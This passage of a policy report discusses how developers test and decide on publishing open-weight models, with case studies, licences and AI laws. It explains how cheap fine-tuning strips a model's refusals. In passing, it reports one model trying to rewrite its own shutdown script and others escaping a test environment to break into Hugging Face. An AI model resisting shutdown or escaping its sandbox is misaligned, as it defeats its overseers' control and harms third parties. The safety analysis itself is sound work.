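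The developer next runs a worst-case fine-tuning test, retraining a copy of the model as an attacker would and measuring what the copy can do. An ordinary test gives only a lower bound on the danger, because the testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. Retraining gives a better idea of the upper bound. Concordia AI and Z.ai call this kind of test a necessary step in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

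How hard the developer should test the model depends on who might attack it. The framework describes four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers who can run LoRA on one machine, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and organisations with resources like the developer's own. A test that imitates only the skilled developer is too weak if a professional team is likely to attack the model, since the team can share its modified version with others.

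The developer then compares the results with models that people can already get, to estimate the marginal risk, which is the risk that this release adds. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made such a comparison for Kimi K3, a few days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to publish its weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the best open model at hacking, and step 28.5 for the best US closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Publishing the weights would therefore give people a noticeably more capable open model, though not one as capable as the best closed models. The tests were preliminary, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

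The developer uses these results to choose how widely to open access. It can start with vetted testers, then offer an API, then add hosted fine-tuning, and publish the weights last. The developer may stop at any stage, and Thinking Machines stresses that the sequence is not fixed and need not end in publication.

Finally, someone has to approve the decision, preferably someone with no financial stake in the launch date. The approval should cover one version of the model and one kind of release. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend new tests after any material change in the training data, the post-training, the tools the model can use or how the developer releases it.

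### gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who ran the worst-case tests, removed the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two sizes, and used reinforcement learning to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text.

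The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High in both subjects. High is the level at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger protections. Existing open models scored close to the retrained gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The team concluded that publishing the weights might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not advance it much. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results, and the company released the weights.

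The comparison with other open models was cautious, because OpenAI retrained gpt-oss but not the others. Retraining the others too would probably have reduced any lead gpt-oss had. The result is also more convincing because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods in 2025. But it can go out of date, because training methods improve and anyone who learns a better one can still apply it to the published weights.

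### Inkling

Thinking Machines brought in four outside organisations before it published Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026. Scale AI looked for ordinary misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tested whether the models would help with weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the models. The organisations found no ability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what open models already allowed. Where they assessed safeguards, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. This is a low bar, because people can easily remove the refusals from all of these models.

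The company's own tests measured the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking and their ability to apply that knowledge in realistic tasks. Other tests used direct harmful requests, and in some of these the models could operate tools. A third set paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. The models' results were in line with those of other open models on all the tests.

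Thinking Machines then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. On weapons and hacking tasks, these versions were still comparable to existing open models. The company describes training the models to comply, but does not mention training them to become better at causing harm, which OpenAI had done. If it trained only for compliance, the test is good evidence about what a skilled developer could achieve with cheap fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about what a professional team could achieve.

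The company also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing harmful abilities easier to use. Test scores can fail to reflect this, because a model that is no better than its rivals can still add risk if it runs on cheaper hardware or needs less expertise.

Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This argument is reasonable for models that are not among the most capable, and the company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models improve. It explained its conclusions without giving scores, so outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was. It has promised a more detailed framework that will include conditions for stopping a release.

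### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model also became much better at exploiting them. According to the model card, its hacking ability developed faster than the company expected.

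Z.ai published scores on three tests. CyberGym measures how well a model finds known flaws, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym measure how well it turns flaws into working attacks. The ExploitGym score in the table is the number of tasks solved out of 869, with a six-hour limit per task.

| Model | Weights | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 77.2% | 24.4% | 39 |
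| Kimi K3 | Open | 80.0% | 32.2% | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open since August 28 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 130 |
| Fable 5 | Closed | 83.8% | 78.0% | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 83.6% | 76.5% | 293 |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than the two closed models at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Its lead over other open models at finding flaws was also small, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 83.3% on CyberGym. But at exploiting flaws, it was far ahead of the other open models with published scores, so Z.ai could not argue, as Thinking Machines had, that equally capable models were already available for download.

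During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and said it would test and strengthen its safeguards. It published the weights on August 28 (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

The delay helped defenders, but it is hard to tell how much. Z.ai said on the day of the announcement that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is very little time for software makers to fix serious flaws and for their customers to install the fixes. Any new refusals that Z.ai trained into the model would have been easy to remove after publication.

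The model card doesn't include results from the two weeks of extra safety evaluation, so nobody outside Z.ai knows what the evaluation found or what finding would have persuaded the company to wait longer.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement came from post-training. Because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, a sufficiently skilled and well-funded team could have made a similar improvement without Z.ai. A worst-case test that only removed GLM-5.2's refusals would have badly underestimated what was possible with its weights. OpenAI's more demanding method would have been more likely to reveal that potential.

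### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek turned this kind of judgement into a standing policy. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese company published a summary of its rules for managing severe risks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now approves a model's online service and the publication of its weights separately, so it may approve a model for the service but not for publication.

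The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. Loss of control has some immediate relevance, because an outside test had recently found a DeepSeek model trying to rewrite its own shutdown script. The company assigns a separate tier in each area:

| Tier | Ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
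|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how near the model is to DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a written record of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

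Assigning tiers by area makes sense because an average score can hide a dangerous strength. A model with mediocre scores in mathematics, writing and biology could still be the best open model at hacking.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that every candidate for publication must also be tested without the filters around DeepSeek's online service. This covers the first step of the procedure, but it is a weaker test than the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because the model keeps its trained refusals unless DeepSeek also retrains it.

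Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes DeepSeek's ethics committee, which has at least seven members, including a chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, from teams such as management, security, law, policy, product and operations. The company can invite outside experts when it thinks they are necessary. It also keeps the people who evaluate a model organisationally separate from those who manage its release. These measures help protect against a rushed launch, but the committee is internal, and outsiders have no power to stop a release.

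If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the capability is the hardest option to carry out well, because retraining easily restores it.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and has set no numerical limits. Future model cards will have to state which risks the company evaluated and why it decided to publish the weights. But DeepSeek does not commit to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model, even though that is the analysis outsiders would most want to read.

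### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company has trained a model called Kestrel. It is average in biology and poor at manipulating people, and tests find little sign that it would escape control. In the simulated attack on a company network, it reaches step 17 of 32, the same as the best open model. The leading closed models reach step 28.

Under DeepSeek's rules, Kestrel is L1 in three areas and L2 in hacking, because it ties with the best open model there. The hacking result alone sends it to the ethics committee, even though it is harmless in biology. Meanwhile, the company could approve Kestrel for its online service, where it can run filters and close accounts.

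The company now retrains a copy of Kestrel on hacking exercises, and the copy reaches step 22, five steps further than the existing open model gets without retraining. A fair estimate of marginal risk compares the copy with the open model after the same training, because attackers could retrain that model too. If the open model then reaches step 21, publishing Kestrel adds only one step.

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 would classify Kestrel differently. It assigns a model to one of three zones based on how much harm the model could do and how well society could cope with that harm. The assessment covers where people might run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how good the defences are. A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. The developer can then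 publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

Kestrel would probably be rated green for biology. Its hacking ability is harder to rate, but yellow seems the better choice because a retrained copy could carry out much of an attack on a small company with weak defences, of which there are many. The argument for green is that Kestrel adds only one step to what attackers can already do. The developer could give security firms early access and then open an API while it decides whether to publish the weights.

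Later events would also affect the tiers and zones differently. If a rival published a model that reached step 20, Kestrel's hacking tier would fall from L2 to L1 and the company would no longer need the committee's approval, even though Kestrel would be as dangerous as before. Kestrel's zone should improve only if the defences did, or if the model turned out to be less harmful than the company had thought. The tiers are easier to apply because that mostly means comparing test scores. Assigning a zone means answering a better question, but two competent teams could easily disagree about the answer.

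The framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. DeepSeek includes loss of control. A company using the framework would need another source of rules for a model that resisted shutdown.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Both sets of rules depend partly on how the best open models compare with the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking skill in July 2026. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

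AISI gave GLM-5.2 and other models 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program or exploiting a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In long simulated attacks, where a model has to plan and carry out many steps, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

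Later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

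The gap between closed and open models gives defenders some warning. When a closed model acquires a new hacking skill, they have several months to prepare before people can download a model with similar skill and no enforceable filters. But the length of the gap alone is a poor measure of the danger. If closed models are improving quickly, open models that stay six months behind them are too.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy, a simulated network, on every completed run with their hacking safeguards turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Zero Energy has stronger security than the network used to test Kimi K3, and its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it. If open models stay about as far behind closed ones as they are now, an open model will probably be able to break into Zero Energy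 in 2027.

### When a small addition matters

The argument from marginal risk is that if a dangerous ability is already cheap and easy to obtain, withholding another model with that ability protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. The argument applies well to Inkling, because models at least as strong in the dangerous areas were already available for download.

The decision to publish depends heavily on which capabilities count as already available to attackers. A closed model may be better at hacking than an open one, but an attacker who uses it has to get past the developer's filters and avoid losing the account. CAISI and AISI turned off the closed models' safeguards when they compared them with Kimi K3. That is the right way to measure skill, but attackers may not be able to use all of it. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the same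 tests. A comparison with other open models is therefore more informative than one with closed models, unless there is good evidence that attackers routinely get past the closed models' filters.

Another difficulty is that small increases in capability add up. Suppose every developer may publish a model that scores up to 10 percentage points more than the best open model on a hacking test. Five releases could take open models from 24% to 74%, and each developer could truthfully say it had added only a little. Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge this problem and advise developers to review cumulative trends from time to time.

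Something similar happened faster in the summer of 2026. In Z.ai's comparison, the best ExploitBench score by an open model rose from 24.4% in June (GLM-5.2) to 32.2% in July (Kimi K3) and 54.4% at the end of August (GLM-5.3). The July gain might have passed as a small addition, but the August gain of 22 points was too large for that.

DeepSeek's tiers have the same problem because their reference points move. Each strong open release raises the ceiling for L1, and each strong closed release raises the threshold for L3. The red lines therefore matter more, since they don't depend on what rivals have released. A developer could also compare its model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of a year ago, and not only with the latest one.

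Developers can reply that withholding one model changes little because another company will soon publish something similar. The table of GLM-5.3's results allows a rough test of this claim. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, the best open model in that table would have been Kimi K3, which scored more than 22 points lower on ExploitBench. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI published in November, probably closed that gap. If so, withholding GLM-5.3 would have given defenders at most two to three extra months, and less if another company had published an equally capable model sooner.

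How much that matters depends on what defenders would have done with the time, which is much longer than the two weeks Z.ai gave them. The reply is therefore strong for a mid-ranking model, whose absence few people would notice, and much weaker for one that would set a new record among open models.

The reply also depends on what other developers do, and each of them can use the same excuse. Only a few companies publish the weights of models that are among the best at hacking, so they could in principle agree on a shared limit. DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken a small step toward this. DeepSeek's policy refers to red-line categories that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published earlier, and the framework that Z.ai helped to write adopts the same red lines. However, neither company has agreed to hold back a model if the other does.

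### The benefits of openness and the reasons for keeping some models closed

Open weights let outsiders check a model for themselves. Customers of a closed API could not have made the measurements that revealed how shallow trained refusals are. AISI also says some of its safety research needs access to the weights.

Defenders can use open models in ways that a closed provider may refuse. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked its requests. Defenders can also build new tools by fine-tuning open models. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in a US government competition to find and fix software flaws had fine-tuned a model for the job. OpenAI made its gpt-oss-safeguard filters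 by fine-tuning gpt-oss.

Open models also spread some of the power that would otherwise belong to a few companies. A university can adapt one to a language that commercial developers neglect, and a hospital can run one on its own computers and keep its patients' records there. Publication is risky because it is permanent, but permanence helps these users because no supplier can change or retire the model they depend on. The bank in the earlier example fine-tuned a hosted model, which its supplier could change or retire.

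Publishing the weights doesn't benefit everyone equally. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and, according to Cornelißen, needs at least 217 GB to run, so most people can't run it on their own computers. Cost is less of an obstacle to renting an open model than it was. AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6, and the lower price is available to attackers as well as defenders.

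The main argument for keeping the strongest models closed is that it gives defenders more time to patch their systems. A developer that runs its model itself can give defenders access first, watch for misuse and block attackers it identifies. Once the weights are public, attackers and defenders have the same model, but an attacker needs only one unpatched system. Axios reports that researchers at the security company Dream found attackers already using open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

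Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with hacking skill at or near the highest level would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat. It cites a July test in which Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target program in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Neither Brockman nor Z.ai is a neutral judge, because OpenAI sells closed models and Z.ai, which promises defenders an "open shield", competes by publishing its weights. The July result was reassuring only about Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 scored much higher on the same test a month later, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Mythos 5 by the end of the year.

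Publication is easiest to justify when a model remains behind the best open models even after a serious attempt to make it dangerous. A model that is much better at hacking than any open model should stay closed for longer than two weeks, with vetted defenders using it in the meantime. The developer has to judge how long, but can tie the release date to something measurable, such as how many of the serious flaws the model found have been fixed.

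Biological risks probably call for a longer delay before publishing the weights than software security risks do. A software company can send out a patch in a day, so a few months' head start may be enough to fix the worst flaws. Vaccines and screening of DNA orders take much longer to put in place, so the same few months would achieve much less.

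## Licences, usage rules and laws after the handoff

A developer that has published a model's weights can no longer filter requests or close accounts, but it may still have legal rights against people who use the model. Governments can impose further duties, whatever the licence permits. Licences and laws can help settle who is to blame after something has gone wrong, and they can deter a company with customers and money to lose. Stopping an anonymous person who downloads a model to commit a crime is much harder, and even a rule that assigns blame well may not help.

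### From MIT to a security review

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Anyone may run, change, share or sell the model if they keep the copyright notice and licence text with it. The licence disclaims all warranties, so a company whose product fails because of the model will find it hard to recover its losses from Z.ai. The licence also contains no safety conditions, so it allows a downstream party to remove the model's refusals and sell the result.

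Google and Meta used to attach their own terms to Gemma and Llama, but both companies have switched to Apache 2.0, as Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*. Apache 2.0 is nearly as permissive as MIT, though anyone who passes on a modified version must mark the files they changed. Older models keep their original terms. Llama 3.1 still comes with a list of prohibited uses, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it came out need Meta's permission to use it.

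Some Chinese developers have instead moved toward more restrictive licences. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a business that sells access to a model ("Model as a Service") needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 sets the threshold at $10 billion and requires a security review. The rest of the text follows the MIT licence almost word for word. Cornelißen explains that the review clause covers companies that give outsiders meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data. It exempts finished products with the model built in, and services that only relay requests to another host. The bank could therefore use GLM-5.3 in its app without a review, however large its revenue.

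Reviewing the largest hosts makes some sense, because they could run filters for millions of people. But Z.ai decides what the review covers, and the licence does not specify what a host must show. Brand and Lambert add that the licence leaves "affiliates" undefined. A large cloud company can avoid the review by offering GLM-5.2 or the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which are both under the plain MIT licence. Smaller hosts need no review, though their filters may well be worse.

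### Thinking Machines' usage policy

The policy that Thinking Machines attaches to its published weights, last updated on July 15, 2026, is much broader. It prohibits uses ranging from weapons to spam, as well as removing the model's safeguards for any of those purposes. The sentence about safeguards is awkwardly written, but it seems to allow a researcher to remove refusals in order to study them. It is less clear whether the policy allows security work, because the ban on creating "cyberweapons or malicious code" has no stated exception for authorised tests. An engineer who wants to write an exploit to check a patch might need the company's written agreement.

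Anyone who offers the model to others is also responsible for those users' compliance with the policy. If the bank built its assistant on Inkling and a customer used it to write phishing emails, the bank would be responsible for the breach. It would also have to tell customers about known material limitations and risks. It could not let the model reject loan applications by itself, because the policy prohibits automated decisions that affect people's financial rights.

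Thinking Machines can change the policy at any time, and anyone who keeps using the weights accepts the new version. The company promises only reasonable efforts to notify people of material changes. A bank that downloaded the weights to avoid changes to a supplier's rules would still formally be subject to those changes.

### Who could enforce these terms

| Terms | Main duty after download | Who is easiest to hold to it |
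|---|---|---|
| MIT (GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3-Flash) | Keep the notices | Companies that redistribute the model |
| Apache 2.0 (newer Google and Meta models) | Keep the notices and mark changes | Companies that redistribute the model |
| Kimi K3 | Sign an agreement above $20 million | Hosts that advertise the model |
| GLM-5.3 | Pass a security review above $10 billion | The largest cloud companies |
| Thinking Machines' policy | Avoid the listed uses and answer for one's users | Companies with public products |

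In each case the developer would normally have to bring the claim. Someone who loses money to a scammer usually cannot sue for breach of a licence between the scammer and the developer. Before suing, the developer would have to learn of the breach, identify who committed it and decide that a lawsuit was worth the cost.

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects a model's weights, because a training program sets the numbers rather than a person. If copyright doesn't apply, the developer has to rely mainly on a contract, which is difficult to enforce against someone who got a copy from a third party and never agreed to the contract's terms.

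Commercial clauses are the easiest to police because hosts have to advertise, whereas people who use a model for phishing keep it hidden. In July 2026, Willison found seven providers selling Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Moonshot could read the list and check whether each provider needed an agreement.

No developer appears to have won a court case over the misuse of downloaded weights. Meta bans military use of its models, but the Chinese military has allegedly used them.

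### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to people whether or not they accepted a licence, and public authorities enforce it. Its duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, usually the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

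The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

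The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same fraction. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the July 2026 amendments to the Act and lists no change to the fraction.

GLM-5, an earlier model in Z.ai's series, shows how high the threshold is. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. *GLM-5 Scales Up* gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion pretraining tokens. Suppose the bank fine-tunes all of GLM-5's weights on its 5,000 chats, each 1,000 tokens long, and goes through them three times:

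| Training | Tokens | Operations | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5's pretraining | 28.5 trillion | $6.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 100% |
| The bank's fine-tuning | 15 million | $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.00005% |
| An attack with as much text as in *Deep Ignorance* | 305 million | $7.3 \times 10^{19}$ | 0.001% |
| The Commission's threshold | 9.5 trillion | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 33% |

The bank does not become a provider, because it would have to do about 630,000 times as much training to count as one. If the bank neither knew nor could estimate GLM-5's original training compute, the Commission would use a default threshold of about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations instead. The bank would still need about 9,000 times as much training to reach it.

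The Apertus 1.5 team trained its small model on about 4 trillion more tokens, or 27% of the original 15 trillion. An outside group doing the same pretraining would not have reached the threshold by that work alone. The Commission expects few modifiers to qualify at present, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* notes.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including the new training data. The copyright policy and the public summary also need to cover only the added data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

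With hosted fine-tuning, it may be unclear whether the customer or the original provider changed the model. The Commission decides case by case and treats control of the weights as an important factor.

### What the compute test misses

Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. A hundred harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, and the attack in the table, which restored dangerous knowledge to a much smaller model, would use 0.001% of GLM-5's pretraining compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes Hacker and Holweg's alternative, which would count jailbreaking and substantial fine-tuning as substantial modifications. This is closer to the real concern but harder to apply, because a company can quickly calculate its compute, while lawyers could argue for months about whether fine-tuning was substantial.

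The Commission's one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could treat a job below that threshold as significant if it greatly increased systemic risk. However, the FAQ says that companies become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third, and a company that had relied on this would have a reasonable complaint. Neither the test nor the FAQ is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

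The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The effects of smaller modifications are presumably foreseeable, so the original provider of a model with systemic risk should consider them before release. A worst-case fine-tuning test is an obvious way to do so.

### Why the open-source exemption ends at systemic risk

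Providers of open-source models don't have to write the two sets of documentation, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. The European Commission reasons that a provider who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been quite transparent. The copyright policy and the data summary are still compulsory, because a model's weights reveal little about its training data.

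This argument does not apply to models with systemic risk, because publishing a dangerous model's weights does not show that anyone has tested for the danger or reduced it. Providers of these models therefore have all the duties, whatever the licence.

The exemption also requires an open licence and no charge for the model. The Commission rejects limits on commercial use and extra terms that apply above a certain number of users, but accepts safety restrictions that are proportionate and based on objective criteria. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences clearly qualify. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't, because of its revenue clause. Z.ai could defend its security review as a safety measure, but its discretion over the review weakens that defence.

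The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. By the estimate above, GLM-5's pretraining was below that level. GLM-5.3 has about the same number of parameters, so it may also be below unless later training added nearly 50% more compute. Yet at release it was well ahead of other open models at exploiting software flaws. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, and GLM-5.3 looks like a good reason to have that power.

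Other developers could deliberately stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a very capable model with less training compute, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting it compute for longer when it answers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that regulators have no independent technical way to check the compute that developers report.

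### The duties that do reach a downstream company

The bank still has duties for the product it builds. Its chatbot must make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) identifies the rules on this kind of labelling and on documenting general-purpose models as the ones that apply most directly to what people share on Hugging Face.

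The bank could also become the provider of a model it had not modified. If the developer's distribution terms clearly exclude the EU, the company that builds the model into a product for the EU market takes over the provider's duties.

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has also prohibited AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, this applies to providers of general-purpose generative AI who fail to adopt reasonable safeguards. The firm recommends filtering the training data and running classifiers on requests and outputs. When a model's weights are published, anyone running it can leave out the classifiers, so only the effects of the filtering are sure to reach users. Regulators will have to decide whether classifiers that can be left out count as reasonable safeguards.

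The penalties are large enough to worry a known company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The Office has also opened a channel for downstream companies to report a model provider.

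Enforcement against companies that build or use AI systems depends more on national authorities. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that only eight EU member states had told the Commission their point of contact by March 2026.

### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois concentrate on companies that train the largest models. Their duties appear in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

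| Law | Main duties of a large original developer | Does it reach someone who modifies the model? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | Only someone who uses enough compute to count as a frontier developer |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Not a modifier with less than $500 million in annual revenue |
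| Illinois, SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | The audits apply only to large frontier developers |

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and a developer's own later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer must publish a new report when it releases a substantially modified version of such a model. The law covers another company that modifies the model only if that company uses that much compute itself. GLM-5's pretraining used about 7% of that amount, so by this estimate the law would not have covered even its original developer.

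These laws can improve what a developer does before a handoff. For example, an audit might reveal that the developer never ran a worst-case fine-tuning test. The laws are weaker after publication, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

### Export controls and pressure on hosts

Governments can act quickly when one company controls access to a model. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. Khawam (2026) recounts this episode in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* and argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

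Fewer restrictions apply to published weights. A US rule of January 2025 restricted exports of some closed models' weights but exempted published ones, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. In May 2025, the government announced that it would rescind the rule.

In 2026 US policy debate turned to Chinese open models. Tech Policy Press reports that some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of US models. Lawfare describes calls to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions.

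Liability for hosting would probably deter large US cloud companies, which have a lot to lose. It would also affect honest users, such as Hugging Face when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are and would do little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favours dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that companies providing access to models are often best placed to act. This holds only for misuse on those companies' own servers.

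### Removal by model-sharing sites

Many people get open models from a few sites, above all Hugging Face. Under its own rules, and without waiting for a court, a site can delete a model, close the uploader's account or make people identify themselves before they download. In 2022, for example, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the site that stores it. A site doesn't take on the provider's duties just by hosting the file, so whether it removes a model depends largely on its own rules and any other laws that apply to it.

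Copies spread too fast for a hosting site to recall a model by removing it. Cornelißen counted 74,544 downloads of one outside group's compressed versions of GLM-5.3 by September 2, days after the model's release. The site would have to find and delete every such version as well as the original. Removal is more useful against a modified model that few people have found yet. It also deters casual users, many of whom will not search a second site.

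### One misused model

Suppose someone using a false name downloads Inkling, trains away its refusals and uploads the result to a model-sharing site. A small hosting company offers the modified model to its customers, and one of them uses it to write scam emails.

Blame is fairly easy to assign under Thinking Machines' policy. The uploader removed safeguards for a prohibited purpose, though someone would have to prove that purpose. The customer committed fraud, and the host is responsible for its customer. The AI Act adds little, since the retraining was far too small to make the uploader a provider. *Beyond Training* cites Kontosis's similar criticism that the Act leaves responsibility for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved. Companies whose identities are known can divide responsibility by contract, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends, but this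 does not help identify an unknown party.

Legal pressure is most likely to work on the host, because it has a registered address and other customers. A letter from Thinking Machines may be enough to make the host drop the model, even if Thinking Machines would never sue. A host has much less to fear in a country where the authorities ignore such letters.

The uploader loses an account but can open another. The customer can download the modified model and run it at home. Fraud is a crime with or without a licence, so the police can still pursue the scammer. Thinking Machines has no log to give them, so they have to find him through the emails or the money.

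## Checks for the party that receives a model

A company or public body that runs a downloaded model has to keep its own logs and test, monitor and repair the model.

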